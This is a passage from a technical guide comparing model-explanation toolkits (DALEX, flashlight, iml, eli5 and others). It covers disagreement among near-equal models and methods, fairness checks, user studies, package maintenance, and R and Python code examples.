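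Ties can also occur without correlation. The team constructed a curve in one variable, spread evenly between −1 and 1, for which the best straight line and the best one-step function have exactly the same mean squared error. The line rises by 1.27 per unit, while the step function jumps by 1.46 at zero and is flat elsewhere.

Bontonou and colleagues, cited in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), found that different kinds of classifier reached similar accuracy on the Cancer Genome Atlas but had substantially different top-ranked genes. A laboratory that used these rankings to choose genes for follow-up might therefore study quite different ones depending on the classifier it picked.

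*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement on 28 datasets with yes/no outcomes. It used two AutoML systems, AutoGluon and H2O, which train many models automatically and return the best. For each dataset, the study collected the models that scored close to the best one, found the variable that most of them ranked near the top, and calculated the share that did not rank it there. When models had to score within a narrow margin of the best, this share was close to zero for AutoGluon on most datasets, but markedly higher for H2O.

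A share of zero is a weak form of agreement, because the models need only one top variable in common. Some of H2O's disagreement may also come from the ranking method, since the team used permutation importance for most models but network weights for H2O's neural networks.

### Disagreement as a test

The two formulas for the flats, f = 2s + 4sc and g = 4 + 4sc, show how a comparison can expose an error:

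| | f | g | Observed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1 | 1 | |
| Permutation importance of location | 80 | 80 | |
| Permutation importance of size | 64 | 40 | |
| Price difference, small to large, outside the centre | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Price difference, small to large, in the centre | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The formulas give location similar importance but differ on size, so size is the variable to check. The observed differences lie exactly halfway between the two predictions.

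*Summary of Dataset-level Exploration*, a chapter of the *Explanatory Model Analysis* draft, recommends comparing a flexible model with a rigid one. If both show the same relationship, it is less likely to be an artifact of either model. If only the flexible model shows it, the analyst may be able to add it to the rigid one, as with the U-shaped effect of construction year in the Warsaw data.

When several models agree on an effect, one model's structure is unlikely to have produced it, but the data still could have, because models trained on the same data share its flaws. Most classifiers trained on Korobov's discussion-group messages, for example, would probably have learned to use the message authors' names. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats matching profiles across all near-equal models as strong evidence that an effect is a stable feature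 of the phenomenon, but the evidence is weaker than that.

When many models perform almost equally well, a chart with a separate curve for each becomes unreadable. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) combines their partial dependence curves into one, with a confidence band. In an example on the energy efficiency of buildings, 90% of the best model's curve for surface area lay inside the band, so the best model was typical of the group.

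When several models perform about equally well, the analyst can also choose among them. Breiman thought simplicity and accuracy were in conflict. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect*, argues that a modern approach can achieve both. If one of the near-equal models is short and readable, there is little reason to use a black box.

### The same data and the same loss

A comparison is fair only if every model is evaluated on the same rows with the same loss. The choice of loss can change which model ranks first. In the benchmark by Woźnica and colleagues, AutoGluon's best model had higher accuracy than H2O's on 24 of the 28 datasets, but H2O's had higher balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, on 21.

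DALEX's defaults can break this rule without a warning. If DALEX treats a logistic regression as a regression model and a forest as a classifier, it measures importance by root mean squared error for the logistic regression and by 1 − AUC for the forest, so the bars have different units. Specifying the same loss in every call prevents this.

The comparison must use rows that no model was trained on. The models should take the same raw columns, with any rescaling inside the prediction function, so that "age" means the same variable on every chart. Comparing Shapley values across models also requires a common background dataset.

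### Several models in one chart

Maksymiuk and colleagues' survey of R packages lists eight designed to plot explanations of two or more models in a single chart, including DALEX and flashlight but not iml.

In DALEX, the analyst builds one explainer per model, runs the same function on each and passes all the results to `plot()`. This code compares the Titanic forest with a logistic regression, using the `logloss` function from the section on importance:

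```r
logit <- glm(survived ~ ., data = train, family = binomial)
logit_dalex <- DALEX::explain(logit, data = x_test, y = test$survived,
                              label = "logit", type = "classification")

importance <- function(e) {
  DALEX::model_parts(e, loss_function = logloss, N = NULL, B = 20)
}
plot(importance(in_dalex), importance(logit_dalex))

age_curve <- function(e) DALEX::model_profile(e, variables = "age", N = NULL)
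plot(age_curve(in_dalex), age_curve(logit_dalex))
```

Each model needs its own label, because the labels identify the models. According to *Plot Variable Importance Explanations*, the importance chart puts the labels in its subtitle and shows ten variables by default. In Python's dalex, the `plot()` method of the first model's result takes the other models' results as arguments. The models can come from different software. R-bloggers' *XAI in the jungle of competing frameworks for machine learning* (2019) shows partial dependence curves, drawn with DALEX, for four models from four frameworks.

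flashlight combines the models first. `multiflashlight()` takes a list of flashlight objects, and any data or metrics in the call apply to all of them, which enforces the common dataset and loss:

```r
logit_flashlight <- flashlight::flashlight(
  model = logit, label = "logit",
  predict_function = function(m, X) predict(m, X, type = "response"))

both <- flashlight::multiflashlight(
  list(in_flashlight, logit_flashlight), data = test, y = "survived",
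  metrics = list(logloss = function(actual, predicted, w = NULL, ...)
    logloss(actual, predicted)))

plot(flashlight::light_importance(both, m_repetitions = 20))
plot(flashlight::light_profile(both, v = "age"))
```

iml has no such function. The analyst has to calculate each model's results separately, add a column with the model's name, join the tables and draw the chart:

```r
logit_iml <- iml::Predictor$new(logit, data = test, y = "survived",
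  predict.function = function(m, newdata)
    predict(m, newdata, type = "response"))

importance_iml <- function(predictor, label) {
  result <- iml::FeatureImp$new(predictor, loss = logloss,
    compare = "difference", n.repetitions = 20)$results
  cbind(model = label, result)
}
rbind(importance_iml(in_iml, "forest"), importance_iml(logit_iml, "logit"))
```

eli5 needs the same steps in Python, and the analyst must use `PermutationImportance` for every model.

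### Champion and challengers

Companies often keep one model in use, called the champion, and test candidate models, called challengers, against it. DALEXtra supports this with a funnel plot, which shows parts of the data where one model is clearly better. According to ModelOriented's *DALEXtra* page, the plot is most useful when the models have similar overall performance.

According to the manual by Maksymiuk and colleagues, `funnel_measure()` splits each numeric variable into groups at its quantiles, five by default. It groups other variables by category, merging categories with fewer than 1% of the rows. It then calculates each model's loss in every group and subtracts the champion's loss from the challenger's. A positive difference means that the champion is better in that group.

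```r
funnel <- DALEXtra::funnel_measure(in_dalex, list(logit_dalex),
                                   measure_function = logloss, nbins = 5)
plot(funnel)[[1]]
```

The groups can also come from columns that the models don't use. ModelOriented's example with the Warsaw flats adds the surface area per room and also includes the observed price. Groups based on the observed outcome need the same care as residuals plotted against it, because a model whose predictions lean towards the average will tend to look good in the middle groups and bad at both ends.

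The funnel plot compares the size of the errors and ignores their direction, so it would show no difference between f and g, which are each wrong by 1 on every flat. It also makes many comparisons without a significance test. Seven variables with five groups each give 35 differences, and even if the two models were equally good everywhere, one or two would probably look significant at the usual 5% level. Any subset where one model looks better therefore needs to be checked on new data before anyone acts on it.

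DALEXtra can also chart several performance measures at once with `overall_comparison()`, and plot each model's test loss against its training loss with `training_test_comparison()` to expose overfitting. `champion_challenger()` puts any of these comparisons into an HTML report, along with any other explanation that has a `plot()` method.

The R package drifter compares a model with its retrained version by calculating the distance between their partial dependence curves. An analyst can use this distance to decide which of many curves to inspect.

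### Dashboards and generated websites

Colleagues who don't write code can explore a model through a dashboard. modelStudio, an R package, takes an explainer and builds a single HTML file that works in a browser without a server. It contains panels for importance, effect curves, contributions and the data themselves, and the reader can switch between observations with a drop-down menu:

```r
modelStudio::modelStudio(in_dalex, new_observation = x_test[1:3, ])
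```

Arena is a web application for comparing several models. The R package arenar and the `Arena` object in Python's dalex supply it with charts. In R, the analyst can run a live server that calculates charts on demand, or calculate them in advance and share a link to an uploaded file. A dashboard may include real people's details, so the analyst should check a file before sending or uploading it. modelDown, another R package, generates a static website from one or more explainers.

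These tools are in very different states of repair:

| Tool | Evidence of maintenance | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| dalex, including `Arena` and fairness | Release in January 2026 that fixed a fault with a dependency | Maintained |
| DALEXtra reports | Release in January 2026 | Maintained |
| modelStudio | Still available, but a year without an update by November 2024 | Usable, with slow upkeep |
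| arenar | Still available, with few downloads | Usable, but little used |
| modelDown | Last known release in April 2020 | Probably abandoned |

New projects are better off with modelStudio or DALEXtra's report than with modelDown. Some of the evidence on the R packages comes from R-universe, a service that builds and distributes R packages. In November 2026, its list for ModelOriented included modelStudio (704 downloads) and arenar (117) but not modelDown. The year without an update is based on R-universe's *modelStudio* entry. modelDown's release date comes from the survey by Maksymiuk and colleagues, who checked it in March 2021.

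### Fairness checks

Python's dalex can also compare a model's behaviour between groups of people. The analyst supplies each person's group and chooses one group as the reference, which the package calls privileged:

```python
fairness = in_python.model_fairness(protected=gender_test,
                                    privileged="female")
fairness.fairness_check(epsilon=0.8)
fairness.plot()
```

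The check calculates five rates for each group: accuracy, precision, recall, the false positive rate, and the share of people the model predicts as positive. It then divides each rate by the reference group's. With an `epsilon` of 0.8, it flags a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25 as a possible bias. If a lender's model approved 50% of the reference group and 35% of another group, the ratio would be 0.7 and the check would flag it.

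A flag is a reason to investigate and does not prove unfairness. On the Titanic, women survived far more often than men, so an accurate model must predict survival for a larger share of women and will fail the last comparison. When the true rates differ between groups, a model generally can't equalise all five measures, so someone has to decide which ones matter for the intended use.

Biecek and his co-authors added the fairness module in October 2020, according to their changelog. They later added methods for reducing bias, such as reweighting the training rows, and experimental support for regression. The R package fairmodels has similar functions.

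### Do people do better with these tools?

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether people judge a model better with several explanations than with one. Participants audited a random forest that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients with COVID-19, trained on data from 390 patients in Poland. Each participant saw 12 patients and decided whether the model's prediction for each was right. They answered three times per patient, first with a break-down chart, then with an individual profile added, and finally with another profile and Shapley values added. They could consult charts of importance and partial dependence throughout.

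The team analysed answers from 30 people, from machine-learning students to researchers:

| | One break-down | All four charts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement | 52.2% | 65.8% |
| "Definitely" yes or no | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% |

The rise in correct judgements is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but part of it comes from people who stopped answering "I don't know". Among those who gave a yes or no, about 60% were right at first and 69% at the end, a gain of 9 points, compared with 14 when "I don't know" answers are included.

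The study's design limits the conclusions. All participants saw the charts in the same order, and no comparison group spent as long with only one chart, so some of the gain may come from thinking longer. Three experts chose the 12 patients they most agreed on from a set of 24, so the charts were probably more informative than usual. Half of the 12 predictions were wrong, whereas the forest's measured accuracy was about 90%. Someone who always trusted the model would therefore do much better in practice than in the study, so it is unclear whether the charts would help in a hospital. The participants also weren't physicians. Of the 21 who named a drawback of extra charts, 15 mentioned the mental effort.

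*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) adds permutation importance, partial dependence and Kernel SHAP to DashAI, an open-source program for training models without writing code. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts watched a demonstration video and then explained a model of customer churn. Half of each group produced the three explanations one after another, and the other half produced them together.

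All participants opened the explanation screen. The success rates were 100% for permutation importance, 90% for partial dependence, 80% for Kernel SHAP and 90% for comparing all three. The results table lists 20 participants, but the task list assigns the separate explanations to one half and the comparison to the other, so the 80% probably means eight people out of ten. A task counted as a success if the chart appeared and the participant interpreted it aloud, but the published criteria don't require the interpretation to be correct.

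Participants gave the explanations median satisfaction ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. Novices gave somewhat higher ratings than experts (p = 0.082), who wanted more detail. The order of work made no significant difference, but with ten people per group, the study could have detected only a large one. Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's confidence in the model and their sense that it was predictable. The study can't support that, because no group worked without explanations and the trust questionnaire had a low reliability of 0.60. The study also didn't test whether people trusted the model more when it was right than when it was wrong, which is the kind of trust explanations should produce.

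### What a written report should record

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the analysis and get nearly the same numbers:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Data: which rows, how many, held out or not, any weights | Training rows reward memorised noise, and contributions depend on the background |
| Package and version | Defaults change and releases fix errors |
| Loss, and whether scores are differences or ratios | The same shuffles can give 64 or 65 for size in the four flats |
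| Repetitions and sample size | A single shuffle can change the order of similar variables |
| Random seed | It makes shuffles and samples repeatable |
| Models tried, and the reason for choosing one | Equally accurate models can give different explanations |

Results can depend on the package version. According to the changelog by Biecek and his co-authors, version 0.2.1 of Python's dalex fixed errors in Shapley contributions and ALE curves. Version 1.1.0 changed the random seeds in parallel runs, so the same code and seed give different results before and after that release. In R, `packageVersion("DALEX")` prints the version.

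The last row of the table guards against cherry-picking. *X Hacking* (2024) describes the practice of searching for a model that gives a desired explanation while keeping its accuracy acceptable. Its experiments found such models by running ordinary AutoML tools on familiar datasets, with a limited computing budget, and selecting on SHAP values. Readers have no way to notice this practice if a report names only the final model, so the report should also list the near-equal models with their importance scores side by side.

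A caption can give most of the details of the analysis: "Rise in log loss, mean of 20 shuffles, 441 held-out passengers, DALEX 2.5.1, seed 1." Rerunning the analysis with another seed before publishing is worthwhile. If two variables swap ranks, the report should describe them as about equally important.

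## What each toolkit covers

Only the R version of DALEX has a function for each of the six tasks. The table lists the functions for these tasks in the current release of each package, followed by six other features that often determine whether a package suits a job.

| | DALEX (R) | dalex (Python) | flashlight | iml | eli5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model parts | `model_parts()` | `model_parts()` | `light_importance()` | `FeatureImp` | `PermutationImportance`, `show_weights()` |
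| Model profile | `model_profile()` | `model_profile()` | `light_profile()` | `FeatureEffect` | No |
| Model diagnostics | `model_performance()`, `model_diagnostics()` | `model_performance()`, `model_diagnostics()` | `light_performance()`, residual profiles | No | No |
| Predict parts | `predict_parts()` | `predict_parts()` | `light_breakdown()` | `Shapley`, `LocalModel` | `show_prediction()` |
| Predict profile | `predict_profile()` | `predict_profile()` | `light_ice()` | `FeatureEffect`, all rows at once | No |
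| Predict diagnostics | `predict_diagnostics()` | No | No | No | No |
| Interactions | Within one prediction | Within one prediction | `light_interaction()` | `Interaction` | No |
| Surrogate models | With DALEXtra | `model_surrogate()`, `predict_surrogate()` | `light_global_surrogate()` | `TreeSurrogate`, `LocalModel` | `TextExplainer` |
| Case weights | Stored, but not used by every method | In importance | In every method | No | Only for retraining in cross-validation |
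| Several models in one chart | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Text data | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reports | Through add-ons | `Arena` | No | No | HTML, JSON and table output |

The R and Python versions of DALEX differ in one task, diagnostics for a single prediction. Biecek and his co-authors record each method they add to the Python package in its changelog, which does not list these diagnostics.

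Two packages listed for the same task may still do different things. DALEX and flashlight can draw the individual profile of one chosen person. Maksymiuk and colleagues point out that iml calculates a profile for every row, so the analyst has to change the reference data to get one person's profile.

iml and flashlight also order categories differently in ALE curves. iml places similar categories side by side, while flashlight, according to Mayer's manual, keeps the order of the factor's levels, which in R is alphabetical by default. An ALE curve for the Warsaw districts could therefore look different in the two packages.

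### What they share and what only one has

All five packages can rank variables by permutation importance and split a single prediction into contributions from each variable. All except eli5 also draw effect curves and individual profiles. Each package has at least one feature the others lack.

**DALEX** is the only toolkit that checks the model's errors near a single prediction. ModelOriented's function index also lists oscillations, a way to score variables for one prediction that the other packages don't offer. An oscillation is how far the prediction moves, on average, when one variable takes other values and the rest stay fixed. For the large central flat, with a predicted price of 18, the four sizes in the data give predictions of 6, 6, 18 and 18. The average movement is 6, and location also scores 6. Oscillations have no sign and don't add up to the prediction, so they show only how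 sensitive the prediction is to each variable.

**dalex** has the fairness check built in, while R users need the separate package fairmodels. Since version 1.4.0 it has had a module for "aspects", which are groups of variables that depend on each other. An analyst can score fare and class on the Titanic as one aspect, or draw a chart that shows how the scores change as correlated variables merge into larger groups. The R equivalent is a separate package, triplot.

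**flashlight** supports case weights and a grouping argument, `by`, throughout. For a surrogate model, it grows a separate tree for each group. In `light_breakdown()`, `by` limits the background data to rows in the same group as the observation. With `by = "c"`, the function compares the large central flat only with central flats, so the starting average is 12 and size contributes 6, as in the earlier table of backgrounds. flashlight can also report Friedman's H without dividing by the size of the joint effect, which puts the result in the units of the outcome and keeps weak main effects from inflating it.

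**iml** is the only one of the five that draws two-way ALE plots. It also has a built-in LIME-style local model for tabular data.

**eli5** is the only one that highlights words in a document or displays the token probabilities of a language model. It can also handle text processed by scikit-learn's `HashingVectorizer`, which turns each word into a column number without keeping a dictionary. eli5 recovers the words by hashing the vocabulary of some sample documents and matching the results to the columns. According to ELI5's project page, it explains predictions from xgboost and LightGBM but shows only variable importances for CatBoost, another library for boosted trees.

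### The survey of 2020–21

Maksymiuk and colleagues compared 27 R packages and six Python packages against the six tasks, but their coverage marks date from August 2020. They started with a public list of interpretability tools maintained by Patrick Hall and kept the CRAN packages with at least 5,000 downloads. They then searched 15,993 CRAN packages for keywords such as "xai" and "explain", and removed false matches by hand, including packages that explain HTTP codes.

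| Task | R packages with a mark (of 24) | Python packages with a mark (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Model parts | 16 | 5 |
| Model profile | 9 | 4 |
| Model diagnostics | 9 | 1 |
| Predict parts | 12 | 6 |
| Predict profile | 5 | 0 |
| Predict diagnostics | 1 | 0 |

The R column totals 24 because DALEXtra shares a row with DALEX, and because ingredients and iBreakDown, which supply parts of DALEX, have no rows of their own.

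DALEX received all six marks in the survey, flashlight five, iml four and eli5 two. Based on their current manuals, they would receive the same marks today. Changes in the six years since have either added to tasks the packages already covered, such as kernel SHAP in DALEX, or fallen outside the survey's scheme, such as token probabilities in eli5.

Maksymiuk and colleagues have a large stake in the result, which they disclose. Biecek alone is an author of at least ten of the 27 packages. Their only example of predict diagnostics is a density plot of nearby residuals, which is what DALEX's `predict_diagnostics()` draws. Another team might not have made this a separate task, and without it DALEX would have no lead over flashlight. But the marks for the four packages match their manuals, and Maksymiuk and colleagues also left out their own Python package, dalex, which had been available since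 April 2020.

A toolkit needs only one method to get a mark, so the marks are a poor guide to quality, and some are debatable. For example, ICEbox, the R package that Goldstein and colleagues wrote to draw individual profiles, has a mark for average effects but none for individual ones.

The survey described case weights as unique to flashlight, but dalex has used them in permutation importance since version 1.7.1, released in October 2024. A 2026 comparison by Burk and colleagues still lists SHAP-based importance among flashlight's methods, although flashlight dropped it in version 1.0.0.

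### Other Python toolkits

Python users have several other general toolkits:

| | scikit-learn | shap | InterpretML | Alibi | AI Explainability 360 | skater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model profile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model diagnostics | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Predict parts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
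| Predict profile | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Predict diagnostics | No | No | No | Trust scores | No | No |

The shap, InterpretML, AI Explainability 360 and skater columns copy the survey's marks from August 2020, so those packages may now do more. The scikit-learn and Alibi columns are based on the packages' own functions.

**scikit-learn** provides permutation importance, partial dependence and individual profiles in its inspection module, and residual plots in its metrics module. These four tasks need no extra installation, so it is a natural first choice for anyone whose model is already a scikit-learn estimator. It has no way to split one prediction into contributions.

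**shap** is the package that Lundberg and Lee published with their method. In March 2021 it had 12,083 stars on GitHub, compared with 796 for DALEX. It was still changing in 2024, when the dalex developers had to adapt their charts to shap 0.45.0. Analysts can call it from dalex with `type='shap_wrapper'`.

**InterpretML**, from Microsoft, is best known for explainable boosting machines, which people can read directly because they consist of one curve per variable and a few surfaces for pairs of variables. The package also explains black-box models. It can draw a histogram of a regression model's residuals, so its missing mark for diagnostics looks like an oversight.

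**Alibi**, from the company Seldon, adds counterfactual explanations and anchors, which are if-then rules that keep a prediction unchanged. Its trust scores are the closest match in the table to DALEX's diagnostics for a single prediction. A trust score compares an observation's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from examples of the nearest other class. It works only for classifiers and does not use residuals, so it can show that a case is near a class boundary but not that the model has been wrong about similar cases.

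**AI Explainability 360**, from IBM, includes prototypes and rule-based models that are readable by design. **skater** covered three tasks, but its last release was from September 2018 as of the survey's check in March 2021, so it is best treated as abandoned.

### What analysts ask that the toolkits don't answer

The six tasks describe what the packages do, so comparing packages by task can miss things that none of them does. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) instead wrote 112 questions that domain experts, data analysts or data scientists might ask about an analysis. They then checked 23 software tools to see which of the questions they could answer. Ten of the tools are open-source explanation packages, including dalex, Alibi and AI Explainability 360.

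The questions cover the data, the analysis set-up, the training process, the model's output, the model's quality and what to do next. The open-source packages concentrate on the output and often cover the rest inadequately. None of the 23 tools suggests how to improve the data, the model or the training process. Paterakis and colleagues describe Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox as an exception among the open-source packages because it also offers error analysis, fairness measures and data exploration.

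Some of these gaps are hardly faults, since the review acknowledges that nobody expects an explanation package to describe how a search for good model settings went. Even on a relevant part of the workflow, a tool's score is only the share of questions it can answer, with rare and common questions weighted equally.

The paper's list of questions is more useful than its ratings. Three of the five authors work at JADBio, whose product is one of the rated tools, although the paper declares no competing interests. The summary chart also compares existing software with the team's own proposed system, for which they have written no code and done no user studies.

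The 17 questions about a model's output are the most relevant to the five packages in the first table. Six of them concern examples:

- Which training cases most influenced a prediction?
- Were those cases similar to the one being explained?
- How does the model do on typical and untypical cases?
- What small change would lead to a different prediction?
- Which changes would leave the prediction as it is?
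- Is the model very sensitive to changes in its input?

None of the five packages has a method designed for these questions, though DALEX's profiles for an observation's neighbours partly address the last one. An R user who wants to tell a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the decision can use the counterfactuals package, which accepts an iml `Predictor`.

The packages do much better on the other eleven questions. Two of these are about how importance and interactions differ between subgroups. flashlight handles both with its `by` argument, while users of the other packages have to split the data and repeat the analysis for each group.

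### Why residual diagnostics are the thinnest area

Nine R packages in the survey are marked for model diagnostics, but only auditor, DALEX, flashlight and modelDown help with the residuals of an ordinary model. Of the others, mcr doesn't accept models built outside the package, EIX, smbinning and survxai are each restricted to particular kinds of model, and fairness calculates fairness measures. modelDown relies on DALEX, and according to ModelOriented's manual, auditor users should now build their explainers with DALEX's `explain()`. For general residual plots, R users therefore have a choice between the DALEX family and flashlight.

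Part of the shortage may be because residuals require observed outcomes, while effect curves and Shapley values don't. But this can't be the whole reason, because iml and eli5 already use observed outcomes for permutation importance and could calculate residuals by subtracting the predictions from them.

Explanation packages may omit residual plots partly because the plots are simple. A residual plot is an old tool that needs no new algorithm, and many modelling libraries already draw one, so a package's author would gain few users or publications by adding it.

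How the field defines itself probably matters more. Paterakis and colleagues define explainable AI as research on explaining a model's predictions, and note that separate fields such as fairness and error analysis deal with the quality of models. They list 17 questions about quality, and the methods they suggest include calibration curves, confusion matrices (tables of predicted against actual classes) and searches for groups of cases with many errors, but no residual plots. Most of these methods are for classifiers, whose individual residuals are not very informative, as the two parallel bands in the Titanic plots showed. Such a list is much less useful to an analyst who predicts prices or demand.

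Because of this separation, someone who uses only iml or eli5 can produce a complete set of charts for a model without seeing where it makes errors.

The missing check for single predictions is easy to do by hand. For a person on the Titanic, these lines find the 50 most similar passengers and average their residuals:

```r
distances <- gower::gower_dist(person, x_test)
near <- order(distances)[1:50]
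mean((test$survived - p_survived(forest, x_test))[near])
```

The result should match the mean calculated earlier from DALEX's `predict_diagnostics()`, except for differences caused by ties in the distances. The code needs only the data and the prediction function, so it works equally well with flashlight or iml.

### Versions, maintenance and licences

| | Latest release | Licence | State in late 2026 |
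|---|---|---|---|
| DALEX | 2.5.4, 15 July 2026 | GPL-2 or GPL-3 | Maintained |
| dalex | 1.8.0, 20 January 2026 | GPL-3 | Maintained; needs pandas below version 3 |
| flashlight | 1.0.0, 13 October 2025 | GPL-2 or later | Maintained, with infrequent releases |
| iml | 0.11.4, February 2025 | MIT | Works, but no longer actively developed |
| eli5 | 0.16.0, April 2025 | MIT | Works, with long gaps between releases |

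**DALEX** has the most software built on it. Its CRAN page lists 17 packages that import it, including survex for survival models and tidysdm for maps of where species live, while flashlight's lists two. Widespread use means that more people notice quickly when something breaks, though it doesn't guarantee maintenance. The DALEX list also includes modelDown, which R users can still install even though it has had no recent releases.

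**dalex** gets one or two releases a year, and most of the recent changes keep it compatible with other software. Version 1.8.0 replaced a component that had stopped dalex from working and added support for version 6 of the charting library plotly. It also limits pandas, the usual Python library for tables, to versions below 3. If another package in the same project needs pandas 3, the analyst has to install dalex in a separate environment.

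**flashlight** gained most of its methods within seven months. According to its changelog, Mayer released the first version in August 2019 and had added breakdowns, ALE, interaction measures and surrogate trees by March 2020. It has had only two releases since April 2021, in May 2023 and October 2025. The latest fixed bugs but also removed features, so scripts that use its SHAP functions or quartile curves need changes.

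Of these packages, **iml** has most clearly stopped growing. Burk and colleagues, who include its maintainer, Giuseppe Casalicchio, call it "no longer actively developed". In November 2026, the R-universe page of Molnar and colleagues still showed version 0.11.4, and the package passed all nine of its automatic checks, including those on the development version of R. Existing iml scripts should keep working for now, but new methods are unlikely.

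**eli5** had no release between May 2022 and March 2025, then had three in less than a month. The changelog on PyPI, Python's package archive, dates version 0.16.0 to 20 April 2024, which must be a misprint for 2025. The previous version came out on 6 April 2025, and the developers uploaded 0.16.0 with Python 3.12.9, which wasn't released until February 2025.

The licences matter mainly to companies that ship software to customers. A company that distributes a product containing GPL code generally has to offer the source code of the combined program under the GPL. The MIT licence requires only that the copyright notice stay in place. Neither imposes conditions on an analyst who uses a package internally and sends colleagues the charts.

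Among the other Python toolkits, shap, InterpretML and skater had MIT licences when Maksymiuk and colleagues checked in March 2021, and AI Explainability 360 had the similarly permissive Apache 2.0. In 2024, Seldon moved Alibi from Apache 2.0 to the Business Source License, which restricts production use without a commercial agreement.

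## Whether toolkits agree, and how long they take

Two packages may rank the same model's variables differently, though they seldom do when they run the same method with the same settings. Different methods often give different results even when both work correctly, and some methods' results change when they are rerun with a new random seed.

### The same method in different packages

Burk and colleagues compared their package xplainfi with others that offer the same methods. For permutation importance, the others were iml, vip and the Python package fippy. Each package explained a linear model, a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network, using 5,000 simulated rows with two correlated variables and a bike-rental dataset with 12 variables. The team ran 25 replications, gave every package the same training and test rows, and used 50 shuffles per variable.

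The published charts cover the linear model and the boosted trees, which are the easiest to compare between R and Python. Permutation importance was almost identical in every package except vip, which ranked the variables in the same order but gave them different relative scores. This is probably because vip used root mean squared error as its loss, while the others used mean squared error. Taking the root keeps the order but narrows the gaps. For the four flats, size has 44% of the total importance under mean squared error and 47% under root mean squared error.

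Only xplainfi and fippy offered conditional importance. They agreed on the simulated data, where every variable is numeric, but differed on two bike-rental variables, the year and whether the day was a working day. Both packages drew replacement values from a normal distribution, although these variables are categories coded as whole numbers. A normal distribution fitted to a column of zeros and ones can return 0.4 or 1.3, so small differences in how each package draws the values change the score. Both packages have better samplers for such data, but the normal sampler was the only one they shared.

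SAGE gave one unexplained result. The Python package sage matched the others on the simulated data but not on the bike rentals.

The benchmark left out DALEX, flashlight and eli5. Maksymiuk and colleagues had earlier compared DALEX, flashlight and iml on one random forest fitted to the Titanic data. With 50 orders in each package, the Shapley values were very similar. The partial dependence curves differed slightly because the packages used different rows and grid points. This comparison of charts from single runs is weaker evidence than the benchmark, but it supports the same conclusion.

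### Different methods on the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. Instead, they compared the top variables, their order, and their signs.

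The team turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k variables that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared variables that hold the same position, sign agreement counts those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare how two explanations order the variables in a set the analyst chooses.

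They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on a neural network's gradients. For a network trained on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset with seven variables, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but they measured it on the top five of the seven variables. Two random lists of five would share 3.6 variables on average, which gives a score of about 0.7 by chance.

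A follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues had only 14 respondents. Seven resolved disagreements using arbitrary rules based on personal preference, and five did not know how to resolve them. Together they gave 86% of the responses.

More recent studies compare SHAP with LIME directly, and the results vary widely. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) applied both methods to a credit-risk model with 17 input columns. The methods shared eight of their top ten variables, where two random rankings would share about six. But LIME's top variable, owning a home, ranked eleventh for SHAP, possibly because the study ranked variables by coefficient for LIME and by contribution for SHAP. If one applicant in ten owns a home, the average size of the contribution is 0.18 times the coefficient, so a variable can have a large effect on a few people but a small average contribution.

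Agreement also depends on the kind of model. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five variables, with an average of 2.5 for logistic regression and 4 for a random forest. In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, a study of eye movements, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.83 for a random forest and 0.24 for a single decision tree. That study compared LIME explanations of selected cases with SHAP's ranking for the whole dataset, which may explain some of the disagreement.

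*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found correlations of at most 0.11 among SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. This is far below the other results, but it comes from one dataset, which is too little to generalise from. At the other extreme, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compared a new way of splitting predictions with three SHAP estimators on five datasets. The overall rankings had average correlations of 0.91 to 0.93, although explanations of individual predictions may agree less closely.

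*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between explanations of the same kind to differences in how methods fill in the variables they treat as unknown and how they divide up interactions. The flat examples showed both effects, with no errors in any of the numbers. Break-downs and Shapley values divide the interaction differently, so the contribution of size to the large central flat's price can be 4, 5 or 6. In the two-flat city, overwriting columns and drawing only plausible rows gave different contributions for the same model.

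A method's name is therefore not enough to identify it. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for conditional Shapley values, almost all other packages calculate the version that overwrites columns. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that authors always state which version they used. It also warns against choosing a method by a single quality score, because the method that ranks highest on one score often ranks last on another.

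### Rerunning one method with new seeds

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, held the model and the prediction fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new random background of 100 rows. On a credit dataset with 45,000 rows and ten variables, the top-ranked variable for a neural network's prediction differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the variable that most often ranked first did so in about 96% of runs.

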